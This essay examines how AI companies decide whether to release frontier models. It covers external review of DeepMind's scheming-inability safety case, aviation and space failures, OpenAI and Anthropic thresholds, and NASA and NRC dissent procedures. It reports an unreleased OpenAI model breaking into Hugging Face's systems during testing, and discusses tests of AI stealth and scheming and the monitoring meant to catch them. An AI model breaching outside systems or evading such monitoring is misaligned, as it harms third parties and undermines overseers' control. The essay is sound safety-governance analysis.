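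2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a reviewer has to check whether both are true and whether the conclusion is the one needed to decide on release.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses both questions. Six reviewers with experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They worked almost entirely from published documents, though DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft.

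Each reviewer began by reading the case alone and writing down doubts, so that they would not all focus on the same ones. They then checked the wording and logic of each step in the argument, and drew up their own description of the system and list of ways it could lead to harm. They compared the evidence with the claims it was meant to support. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case fails.

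The reviewers found problems with the top claim before they reached any of the science. The claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the paper's argument covers only harm through scheming when the model is used inside the company, and the abstract uses the more cautious "almost certainly". The paper doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

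The first premise depends on the claim that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy, and they offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and both incidents were accidents, so they provide little evidence of how well oversight would catch somebody acting on purpose. The CrowdStrike crash is still a problem for DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight is enough to prevent severe harm, because it happened without any stealth.

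On the second premise, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model could not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The tests mostly examined the model without the tools and other software it would have when deployed. DeepMind had also not shown that the model performed as well as it could on the tests.

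One of the counter-cases makes a more general objection to relying on such tests. Where a failure could kill many people, engineers often have to show that its probability is around one in a billion (in aviation, for each hour of flight). If every test is independent and has a chance p of revealing a failure, the number of tests n that must all go well before one can be 95% confident that the chance is below p is given by:

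(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Showing by testing alone that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure. Engineers in older industries therefore combine testing with other evidence, such as analysis of the design, experience in use and checks on how the manufacturer works. No AI developer comes near this standard, and the reviewers accept that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not peculiar to DeepMind.

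They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case when it decided to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it purely as research. They did not know whether "internal deployment" covered DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees, or how those users would be overseen. DeepMind may have had lists of hazards and targets for reducing them, but it had not published any. Without this information, they could not estimate the residual risk. They also did not try to estimate overall confidence in the argument, because it already had unanswered defeaters.

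The review shows that the published case was not enough to justify a release decision, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. DeepMind may never have meant the case to meet that standard. The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped devise, and also objected that the case broke the rules of the method's notation. That objection should matter less to an approver than the missing definition of severe harm.

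The reviewers mainly recommend that developers state which decision, model version, users and tools the case covers, and for how long. The time limit is especially important for AI. DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but the case relies on the model lacking planning and situational awareness, which the company is working to improve because they make a model more useful. Developers should also identify the weakest parts of the argument and say what evidence would overturn it. The reviewers would also like a case that supports a release to list the company as its author, rather than named employees, since people find it easier to criticise a document when no colleague's name is on it. Where evidence has to stay confidential, developers should acknowledge that it exists and show it to trusted reviewers.

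### The Nimrod safety case

A bad safety case can be worse than none, because people may stop looking for a danger they believe somebody has dealt with. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for it with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The consultancy fees were more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

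The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) blamed all three organisations. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". One of these was the fire hazard from a hot-air duct close to the fuel system, which probably destroyed XV230. At the handover, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports.

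According to the Review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. NASA's managers had taken similar reassurance from the shuttle's earlier flights. The Nimrod team treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed, whereas Lord Cullen, in a later inquiry into a rail crash, wrote that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk".

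In *Zen and Safety Cases*, a speech he gave after becoming a judge, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety". He complained that safety cases were too long, obscurely written and routinely outsourced, that the people who operated the aircraft had too little input, and that audits checked only whether the writers had followed the process. He wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be short, readable and written in-house. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that the writers would start by looking for risks.

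A non-expert at the handover could have caught the worst of this by asking how many hazards were still open, even though it takes an engineer to judge whether a hot-air duct might ignite leaking fuel.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the trouble starts when a company asks people to argue that a system is safe, because they will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Even honest experts are prone to this confirmation bias. Leveson would rather ask engineers to show that the system is unsafe, and to analyse from the start of the design how it could cause an accident. In a 2011 critique of safety cases, she also pointed out that there was little evidence that they work.

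Defenders of safety cases reply that authors can be required to search for defeaters. DeepMind's authors did this quite conscientiously. They had already raised at least nine of the defeaters on the reviewers' list, including that their tests might be too specific and that their human comparison group was small. Yet they concluded that the case would hold for the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why those were acceptable. Listing defeaters can make a case look self-critical without changing its conclusion, so an approver should check whether the case also answers them.

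Another reply is to attach a level of confidence to each claim. Even rough numbers can show that the whole case is weaker than any of its parts. In the example of model M, suppose the specialists are 95% sure of sub-claim A, 90% sure of B and 80% sure of C. The argument needs all three, so the doubts can add up to 5 + 10 + 20 = 35%, and the case may support the top claim with only 65% confidence. (M could still be safe if a sub-claim were false, but this case would no longer show it.) A director can do that addition, but believable numbers are hard to get. Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how much more likely each test result was if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They found the estimates too subjective to publish and the results not directly useful, though the exercise made them examine the evidence more carefully.

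The most convincing reply is to have other people attack the case. Barrett and colleagues began, as Leveson recommends, by trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they found gaps that DeepMind's list of defeaters had missed. Anthropic had a separate internal team critique its sabotage report and gave an unredacted version of the report to METR, an independent nonprofit. The internal team and METR both disputed some details but accepted the conclusion. Critics are biased too, because people asked to find faults will find some in any document, so an approver needs to know which faults would change the decision. As QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case shows, an independent adviser also has to read the document under review.

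These replies only partly answer Leveson's objection. A reviewer who comes in at the end still works on a question the authors framed, and may never think of a danger the authors left out. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to list the risks themselves before reading the developer's list.

### Who gets the most out of a safety case

Safety cases mostly help expert reviewers. When six reviewers first read DeepMind's case, those with more experience of AI, testing and safety engineering found more of the problems, although all six had studied the method beforehand. A non-expert director would presumably find fewer still. A safety case may even mislead a reader who cannot check the links in its argument, because a neat diagram with evidence under every box looks more thorough than an ordinary memo. No published experiment seems to have tested whether executives make better decisions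 with a safety case than without one.

But an approver without technical skill could have spotted some of the most serious gaps in both the DeepMind and Nimrod cases, including an undefined term in the top claim, an unclear set of users, and many hazards that nobody had closed. Reading only the top claim, the assumptions and the unanswered defeaters is enough to find gaps like these in an hour, and is probably the best way to spend an hour on a 60-page document.

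The approver depends on the reviewer for everything else, and the structure of a safety case helps them both. A reviewer can write that sub-claim C is unsupported, that the rest of the case depends on it, and that two more weeks of outside testing would settle the question. The chief executive can then weigh a two-week delay against a specific doubt, which is much easier than acting on "I am not comfortable with this release." This works only if the case exists before the release and the reviewer has had time to read it. One round of review took Barrett and colleagues about four months of one person's working time, so a company that releases several models a year would have to start reviewing each model while still building it.

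## Rules set before the decision: thresholds, burden of proof and conditions

A company can settle some of the technical questions in a release decision months before the model is ready, when no launch date depends on the answers. It writes down which test results will require which safeguards. In launch week, the approver mainly checks whether the company has followed those rules, which is much easier for a non-expert than judging whether a model is safe.

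### Launch criteria and stopping rules

NASA's launch commit criteria are written conditions for continuing a countdown. One weather rule forbids a launch for 30 minutes after lightning within 10 nautical miles of the pad or flight path, with some exceptions. On 27 May 2020, the launch team called off SpaceX's first flight with astronauts about 17 minutes before liftoff because the weather did not meet the criteria, even though the US president had come to watch. The astronauts flew three days later. Because the limits were already set, nobody had to argue that afternoon about how much lightning was too much.

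A list of release criteria helps only with the dangers on it. The space shuttle's launch criteria set a minimum air temperature of 31°F, which Challenger met, but no criterion covered the temperature of the O-rings that failed. A company therefore also needs a rule for dangers it has not listed, such as holding a release until somebody has examined any objection to it.

Clinical trials show why it matters to fix a rule before seeing the data. Suppose researchers check a trial's results five times and stop as soon as a difference looks significant at the usual 5% level. A useless drug then has about a 14% chance of appearing to work, because each check adds another chance of a false positive. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a common remedy in 1979. With five checks, their method requires a result at the first check that chance alone would produce about once in 200,000 trials, and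 at the last check one that chance would produce about once in 24. An independent committee reviews the interim data and advises the sponsor whether to stop. The committee can depart from the rule but must explain why.

AI evaluators face the same temptation to keep only the most reassuring result. Suppose a test correctly flags a dangerous model 80% of the time, and the company runs it five times with different settings. If the runs are independent, all five flag the model only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so a company that kept the most reassuring result would clear the dangerous model 67% of the time. The approver can prevent this without understanding the test by asking for the planned number of runs and the results of all of them.

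### How an AI threshold works

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. Because the baseline year is fixed, small increases from one model to the next count toward the threshold. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, a long series of these increases could pass without crossing it.

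Nobody can test directly whether a model meets this definition, since that would mean helping novices to make weapons. OpenAI uses proxy tests, with questions about five stages of the process, from the first idea to the release of the agent. It sets a score in advance, called an indicative threshold, and a model that reaches this score may have reached the defined level.

A proxy can be badly wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would reduce deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two of these drugs against a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

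Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests used as proxies for biological risk. The company can therefore no longer use these tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high (Anthropic, 2026). It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

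A threshold needs a margin because the proxy it relies on is imprecise. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers might achieve, but it does not set a numerical margin. Anthropic once required a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in effective training compute. In 2024 it admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence (Anthropic, 2026).

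The rule then links the threshold to safeguards. At its High level for biology, OpenAI must have security controls against theft of the model and, before outside release, protections against misuse. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what score it must reach. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to filters at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose, along with access controls and continued attempts to break them.

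The last step, deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold, requires judgement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the scores but makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some discretion is sensible, because a test may turn out to contain errors, but it means that a score above the preset level only starts a discussion. The group must also judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version of the framework (PF), objects that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

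More precise definitions still require judgement, but about a different question. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which the company defines partly as doubling the rate of progress. If effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at double the rate. Anthropic must then decide whether it is "plausible" that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling. Competent people could disagree about this even if they accepted the 81-fold figure.

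An approver can therefore check whether the company wrote the definition and scores before the tests, what the results were, and whether each safeguard reached its target. Specialists still have to judge whether the proxy tracks the danger. If the group has overridden a preset score, the approver should see the score, the reason for the override, and who proposed it.

### Who has to prove what

When tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case, as it did on the night before the Challenger launch. Given the same test results, leaders would release the model under a rule of "release unless shown dangerous" and hold it under a rule of "hold unless shown safe".

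American law puts the burden of proof on the company for some products and on the government for others. A company must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. For dietary supplements, a 1994 law requires the government to show that a product is unsafe. After reports of deaths and serious illness, the agency proposed limits on the herbal stimulant ephedra in 1997, but it did not ban ephedra in supplements until 2004.

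The rule "hold unless shown safe" would block every release if "safe" meant free of risk, because nobody could show that. The rule needs to specify how much risk is tolerable, what kind of evidence would show that the risk is within that level, and who must supply it.

In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI treated Astra this way in August 2026 and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

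Requiring heavier safeguards when a test is inconclusive suits tests that can seldom rule an ability out. It also gives anyone who wants lighter safeguards a reason to run a better test. If an inconclusive test instead meant no extra safeguards, a company could avoid them by testing badly.

But a company that treats a threshold as crossed only has to add safeguards, not hold the release, and someone must then decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group must be "confident" that they are before recommending release, so the burden of proof formally stays with those who want to launch. The chief executive can still reject the group's advice, and the framework doesn't specify what evidence would justify doing so.

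Companies may also lower the standard because of what their rivals do. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report by themselves, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it too if the risk from other companies' models plays a major role in the case for going ahead. Anthropic's rule is a good one for other companies to copy, because executives in a race will easily believe the argument that "somebody else will do it anyway".

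### When holding is worth the cost

A simple calculation of expected costs can help a board decide how much proof to demand. Let p be the probability that the model causes severe harm if the company releases it now, and q the probability if the company first holds it and improves the safeguards. H is the cost of the harm and D the cost of the delay. Holding is worthwhile when:

(p − q) × H > D

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a month's delay would cost $400 million and halve the risk of a harm costing $200 billion, which is roughly where OpenAI's definition of severe economic damage begins. The company should then delay release if the probability of the harm is above 0.4%, because halving a 0.4% risk of losing $200 billion is worth $400 million. A test that fails to find a danger will seldom show that the risk is that low. When the possible harm is so much larger than the cost of delay,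 the people who want to release the model should bear the burden of proof.

An approver can also use the formula when specialists disagree, by averaging their estimates. If one specialist puts p at 0.1% and an equally credible colleague puts it at 1%, the average is 0.55%, and holding the model would prevent an expected $550 million of harm at a cost of $400 million. The first estimate alone would favour release, so an approver who hears only that one will make the wrong choice.

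Only p and q require technical knowledge. Directors can discuss H and D at an ordinary meeting and work out the break-even risk. They can later ask the specialists whether a particular model's risk is above or below it, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe.

The calculation has serious limits. Nobody can measure p for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a small change in the guess can reverse the answer. The company bears most of D while strangers would suffer most of H, so a company that counts only its own losses will release too readily. D should also include any harm that delay does to the public, such as keeping a tool from people who defend computer networks. If H is human extinction, almost any p above zero seems to justify waiting, and the formula helps little. Risk also accumulates across releases, so a company that makes 20 releases, each with an independent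 0.4% risk, has a 7.7% chance of causing at least one disaster.

### How exceptions become normal

Rules set in advance lose their force if people keep finding reasons to make exceptions. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Diane Vaughan describes how NASA came to accept O-ring damage, a process she called the normalization of deviance. NASA repeated the same sequence for years. Engineers found a sign of danger and formally acknowledged it. They reviewed the evidence, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew. The safe flight then became evidence in the next review, and engineers came to expect damage that had once surprised them.

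The designers had not intended the shuttle's O-rings to erode at all, but when hot gas burned a third of the way through one, NASA officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed and it has no safety factor. Columbia's specifications likewise allowed no debris to hit it, yet by 2003 managers had come to see foam strikes mainly as a maintenance problem.

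In Vaughan's account, rules can erode without anyone being reckless. Each exception is supported by an analysis, and many of these analyses are right, because some early rules do turn out to be too strict. An approver looking at one exception cannot easily tell whether the organisation is correcting a rule that was too strict or gradually abandoning a sound one, but a list of all the exceptions makes a pattern visible. If Marshall had been required to send Jesse Moore each of its six consecutive waivers of the O-ring constraint, Moore could have asked why a rule that always needed waiving was still in place. An exception should also expire after one release, so that somebody has to ask for it again.

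An AI company can make exceptions permanent by changing the rule. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months so testers would not have to rush. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, it dropped sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the matching security standard had to withstand. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Both changes may have been reasonable, but both made a rule easier to meet at about the time it became inconvenient. Outsiders can notice this only because Anthropic publishes a log of its revisions and lapses.

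### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic made a much larger change to its policy on 24 February 2026. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The original 2023 policy included a promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

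The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" at each threshold that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It keeps a narrower promise to delay. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make the strong argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other situations it would "strongly consider" pausing.

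Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Its main argument was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

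A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the old policy had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, and called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The commenter added that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to pause to depend on other companies, it could have said so.

Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold does not by itself justify the change. Anthropic had already handled this by adding safeguards whenever a model might have crossed one, and it reported that the ASL-3 safeguards had been feasible. The argument from competition is stronger, but it depends on a prediction about rivals and on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Anthropic's staff are badly placed to judge that belief. A promise to pause is most valuable when competitors are close, because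 that is when a company is least likely to pause without one.

Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the policy openly before reaching the higher levels, but it made the change as one of the old thresholds was getting close.

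Four more versions had appeared by July. In April Anthropic clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In May it revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to both thresholds since the previous report. Frequent revision may be unavoidable in a young field, but it makes it harder for directors to compare findings of "not crossed" from one report to the next. They could ask the company to apply both the old and the new threshold to its latest model and report both results.

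The new policy also makes approval harder for a non-expert. Under the old one, a director could ask whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether the matching safeguards were in place. Now the director has to judge whether an argument is strong, which involves all the difficulties of assessing a safety case.

### OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI started to revise its rules after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing in the summer of 2026. Soon after the break-in, OpenAI also found that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability in Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it needed an approach that covered monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release. The old rules concentrated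 on release, but the break-in happened before the model was released. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted by Constantin, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

OpenAI added safeguards quickly. It paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It also required monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. These steps went further than the published framework in several respects.

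OpenAI appears to have released Astra before publishing an updated framework. In April 2025 it had said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The framework also required it to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not yet written. OpenAI therefore had to work out the standard in August, when Astra already needed it. When the company announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, it still linked to the April 2025 text. It released the model two days later and does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December.

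The safeguards OpenAI chose in August may have been good. But a standard written for the model under review, by people waiting to release it, gives an approver little of the protection that advance rules are meant to provide. OpenAI could have avoided this by treating the missing standard as urgent while its best models were still at the High level.

### Approval with conditions

An approver has options between a full release and none. Restricted access, which OpenAI used for Astra's most advanced cyber functions, limits the harm a mistake can do. A staged release also uses evidence from each group of users to inform the next decision. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it looked for signs of misuse.

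Drug regulators have more experience with approvals that can end. The European Union can authorise a drug on incomplete evidence if patients urgently need it, but the authorisation lasts a year and the company must apply to renew it. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that its maker run a further trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the agency did not withdraw the approval until 2023, because it had to make a case for withdrawal while the maker defended the drug. Under an approval with an expiry date, the maker would have had to make a new case for keeping the drug on sale.

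OpenAI's internal monitoring has a good example of a withdrawal trigger set in advance. If the system raises a highest-priority alert and staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Its May 2026 framework also requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. An approver could turn each of those conditions into a trigger.

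The table below lists conditions that an approver might attach to the approval of a hypothetical model with strong cyber abilities. The last column matters most because people are busy after a launch and may do nothing.

| Condition | Example | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited access | Only 200 vetted organisations can use the advanced cyber functions. | Access stays limited. |
| Staged release | The next group gets access after 30 days without serious misuse, once the approver has signed again. | The next stage does not open. |
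| Expiry date | The approval ends after six months, or earlier if the company gives the model major new tools. | The advanced functions switch off. |
| Withdrawal trigger | An outsider finds a jailbreak that works on most forbidden cyber requests, and staff cannot fix it within 48 hours. | The advanced functions switch off until staff have fixed it. |

Conditions can also make an approver too relaxed. "Thirty days without serious misuse" means little if nobody is looking for misuse, or if a capable attacker waits until the thirty days are over. The approver should ask how much misuse the monitoring would probably catch, and who will tell them when it does. Withdrawing a model also becomes harder as customers come to depend on it, so a trigger for withdrawal that seemed reasonable at launch will look extreme six months later. The executive responsible for sales should therefore not be able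 to change the trigger alone.

None of this works if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards and keep the model indefinitely. An approver can still stage such a release by offering the model through the company's own servers first, but publishing the weights cannot be undone, so the evidence for it must be strong enough to hold up over time.

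## How dissent reaches the person who decides

Rules set in advance do not cover every danger, so an approver also needs to hear from specialists who think a release would be a mistake even though the model meets the criteria. A dissent channel gives them a defined way to bring their objections to the approver. NASA built one after the Columbia accident, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has had one for decades.

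### Formal Dissent at NASA

The Columbia investigators recommended that NASA create an engineering authority with no responsibility for a programme's schedule or cost. NASA now has three chains of "Technical Authorities", for engineering, safety and medicine, which are funded separately from the programmes they check. They also run a procedure for objections, which NASA called Dissenting Opinion until 2020 and now calls Formal Dissent (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*).

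Under NASA's governance policy (NASA, 2023), a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. A dissenter has to ask for the procedure by name. When time permits, the two sides write a joint statement listing the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. The statement goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. Managers must record their decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal level by level as far as the NASA Administrator. Anyone who overrules the dissent has to explain why to the dissenter and to the people higher up.

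Two of these steps would help a leader who cannot check the engineering. The joint statement separates the disputed facts from those both sides accept, so the leader doesn't have to. Notifying two levels of management makes it harder for people who have lost patience with an objection to decide that nobody else needs to hear it, as happened with the objection from Challenger's engineers.

The programme manager may "proceed at risk" while a dissent is being appealed, as long as the next level up knows. But a programme cannot accept a residual safety risk without the Technical Authorities' formal concurrence. If human lives are at stake, the people taking the risk must also consent. An AI company could not copy the consent rule, because most of the people a model puts at risk are members of the public.

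NASA sets a high bar for dissent. *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an early set of NASA training slides, calls a dissent "a big deal" and gives "The other alternative is better" as an example of something that does not qualify. The current policy also excludes "vague or unyielding opposition". These rules filter out routine grumbling, but they can also exclude the concerns of an experienced person who can't yet say exactly why they are worried. Roger Boisjoly could not quantify the danger to Challenger, and the testers who felt that a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o was slightly off had no measurement to prove it.

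The same slides state that past dissents led to changes, but NASA does not appear to publish how many people file dissents or how often those dissents succeed.

### The NRC's two procedures

The NRC's procedure for dissent depends on whether the agency has already taken a position. While a document is still a draft, staff whose job is to formally review it can use non-concurrence (Lochbaum, 2015, *Chillin' at the NRC*). Once the position is final, any employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion, according to the NRC. The table compares both procedures with NASA's.

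| | NASA Formal Dissent | NRC non-concurrence | NRC differing professional opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may object | Anyone, whatever their rank | Staff who help to write or review the draft | Any employee or contractor |
| What they write | A joint statement with the other side | The objection and the reasons for it | The agency's position, the objection, and what could happen if the agency ignores it |
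| Who answers | The next level of management | The manager responsible for the document | A senior manager, after a small panel has studied the case |
| How it climbs | Level by level to the Administrator | The objector can file a differing professional opinion once the document is final | On appeal, to the agency's most senior staff official |
| Does work stop? | No, the manager may proceed at risk | The document normally waits for an answer | No, the agency's position stays in force |

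The panel is the NRC's best idea because the objector can propose one of its members, so the managers who took the original position don't choose everyone who reviews it.

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, took his objection through the agency's whole dissent process. New research on nearby earthquake faults had convinced him that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could survive the shaking. He filed a non-concurrence, then a differing professional opinion in 2013. A panel studied his case, and senior officials rejected it in 2014, both initially and on appeal, while the plant kept running. Peck got a detailed written answer, which the procedure promises, but someone without training in seismology would struggle to tell whether it was right.

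Few people use these procedures. NRC staff filed no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, in an agency of roughly 3,000 to 4,000 people. Managers may be settling most disputes informally, as the NRC encourages them to, or staff may be afraid to object. An internal NRC study in 2018 reported that some staff expected that voicing a differing view would damage their careers, although the agency forbids retaliation. At NASA, consultants who surveyed the workforce a year after the Columbia accident found that people did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management. A leader can't tell from a low number of objections whether staff are afraid, and has to find out through an anonymous survey whether they would use the channel.

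### Starliner, 2024

NASA's reforms faced a hard test in the summer of 2024. On 5 June, Boeing's Starliner capsule launched on its first crewed flight, carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and for a while the capsule could not move forward. Controllers recovered four of them, and the capsule docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner or wait for a SpaceX capsule.

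Ground tests showed that heat made a Teflon part in Starliner's thrusters swell and block the propellant. Engineers could not predict how much use the thrusters would tolerate on the return flight. *Whither Starliner?* (The Space Review, 2024) reports that NASA's head of safety, Russ DeLoach, told reporters he was "very hyper-focused lately on this concept of combating organizational silence". Officials responded to rumours of formal dissents by saying that nobody had made a decision yet, so there was nothing to dissent from.

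On 24 August the Administrator, Bill Nelson, joined other leaders at a formal review. SpaceNews reported that every NASA representative favoured bringing the capsule back empty, though two senior officials called the decision very close, and that Boeing was willing to fly the crew home. Starliner landed safely two weeks later. A different thruster failed during the descent, and investigators later concluded that losing its one remaining backup would have killed any crew aboard.

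In September 2024, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that reports to NASA and Congress, praised NASA's response to the Starliner anomalies and described the process as inclusive, according to *NASA Safety Panel Praises NASA's Response To Starliner CFT Anomalies* (2024). The panel's annual report commended NASA for demanding proof that the flight was safe instead of making dissenters prove that it wasn't, but warned that NASA needed to define more clearly who was in charge, The Spokesman-Review reported.

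Investigators interviewed 66 people and heard a much less flattering account, which NASA published in February 2026. Some interviewees felt they had been expected to show that the capsule was unsafe, the opposite of what the panel had praised. One called the meetings "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in", and others remembered yelling, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). The programme's manager, Steve Stich, had told reporters in September 2024 that it was not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting".

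*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reprints part of NASA's report, which found that many people thought the programme's leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone. "Why bother?" one interviewee remembered colleagues asking. "He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Even the Technical Authorities, whose job is to challenge the programme, felt undervalued or ignored. It took what the investigators called "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision.

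The two accounts may describe different levels of NASA. The panel could see that senior leaders insisted on evidence, while the interviewees mostly described the working meetings below them. Memories of a bitter summer may also have grown harsher by the time investigators asked. But if the interviewees are even roughly right, Nelson could learn little from a unanimous vote in front of him about how hard some people had found it to be heard, and experienced outside observers didn't notice that difficulty either.

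Formal Dissent also helped least during the weeks when people most needed it, because it requires a decision to oppose and NASA had not yet made one. The meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case the crew's return was decided at one. Charlie Precourt, a member of the safety panel, told Ars Technica that NASA's failure to declare a mishap had left it unclear for far too long who owned the risk and who could decide, as Gizmodo reported. An AI company can avoid this by naming the approver, setting a date for the decision, and circulating a provisional recommendation beforehand so people have something specific to object to.

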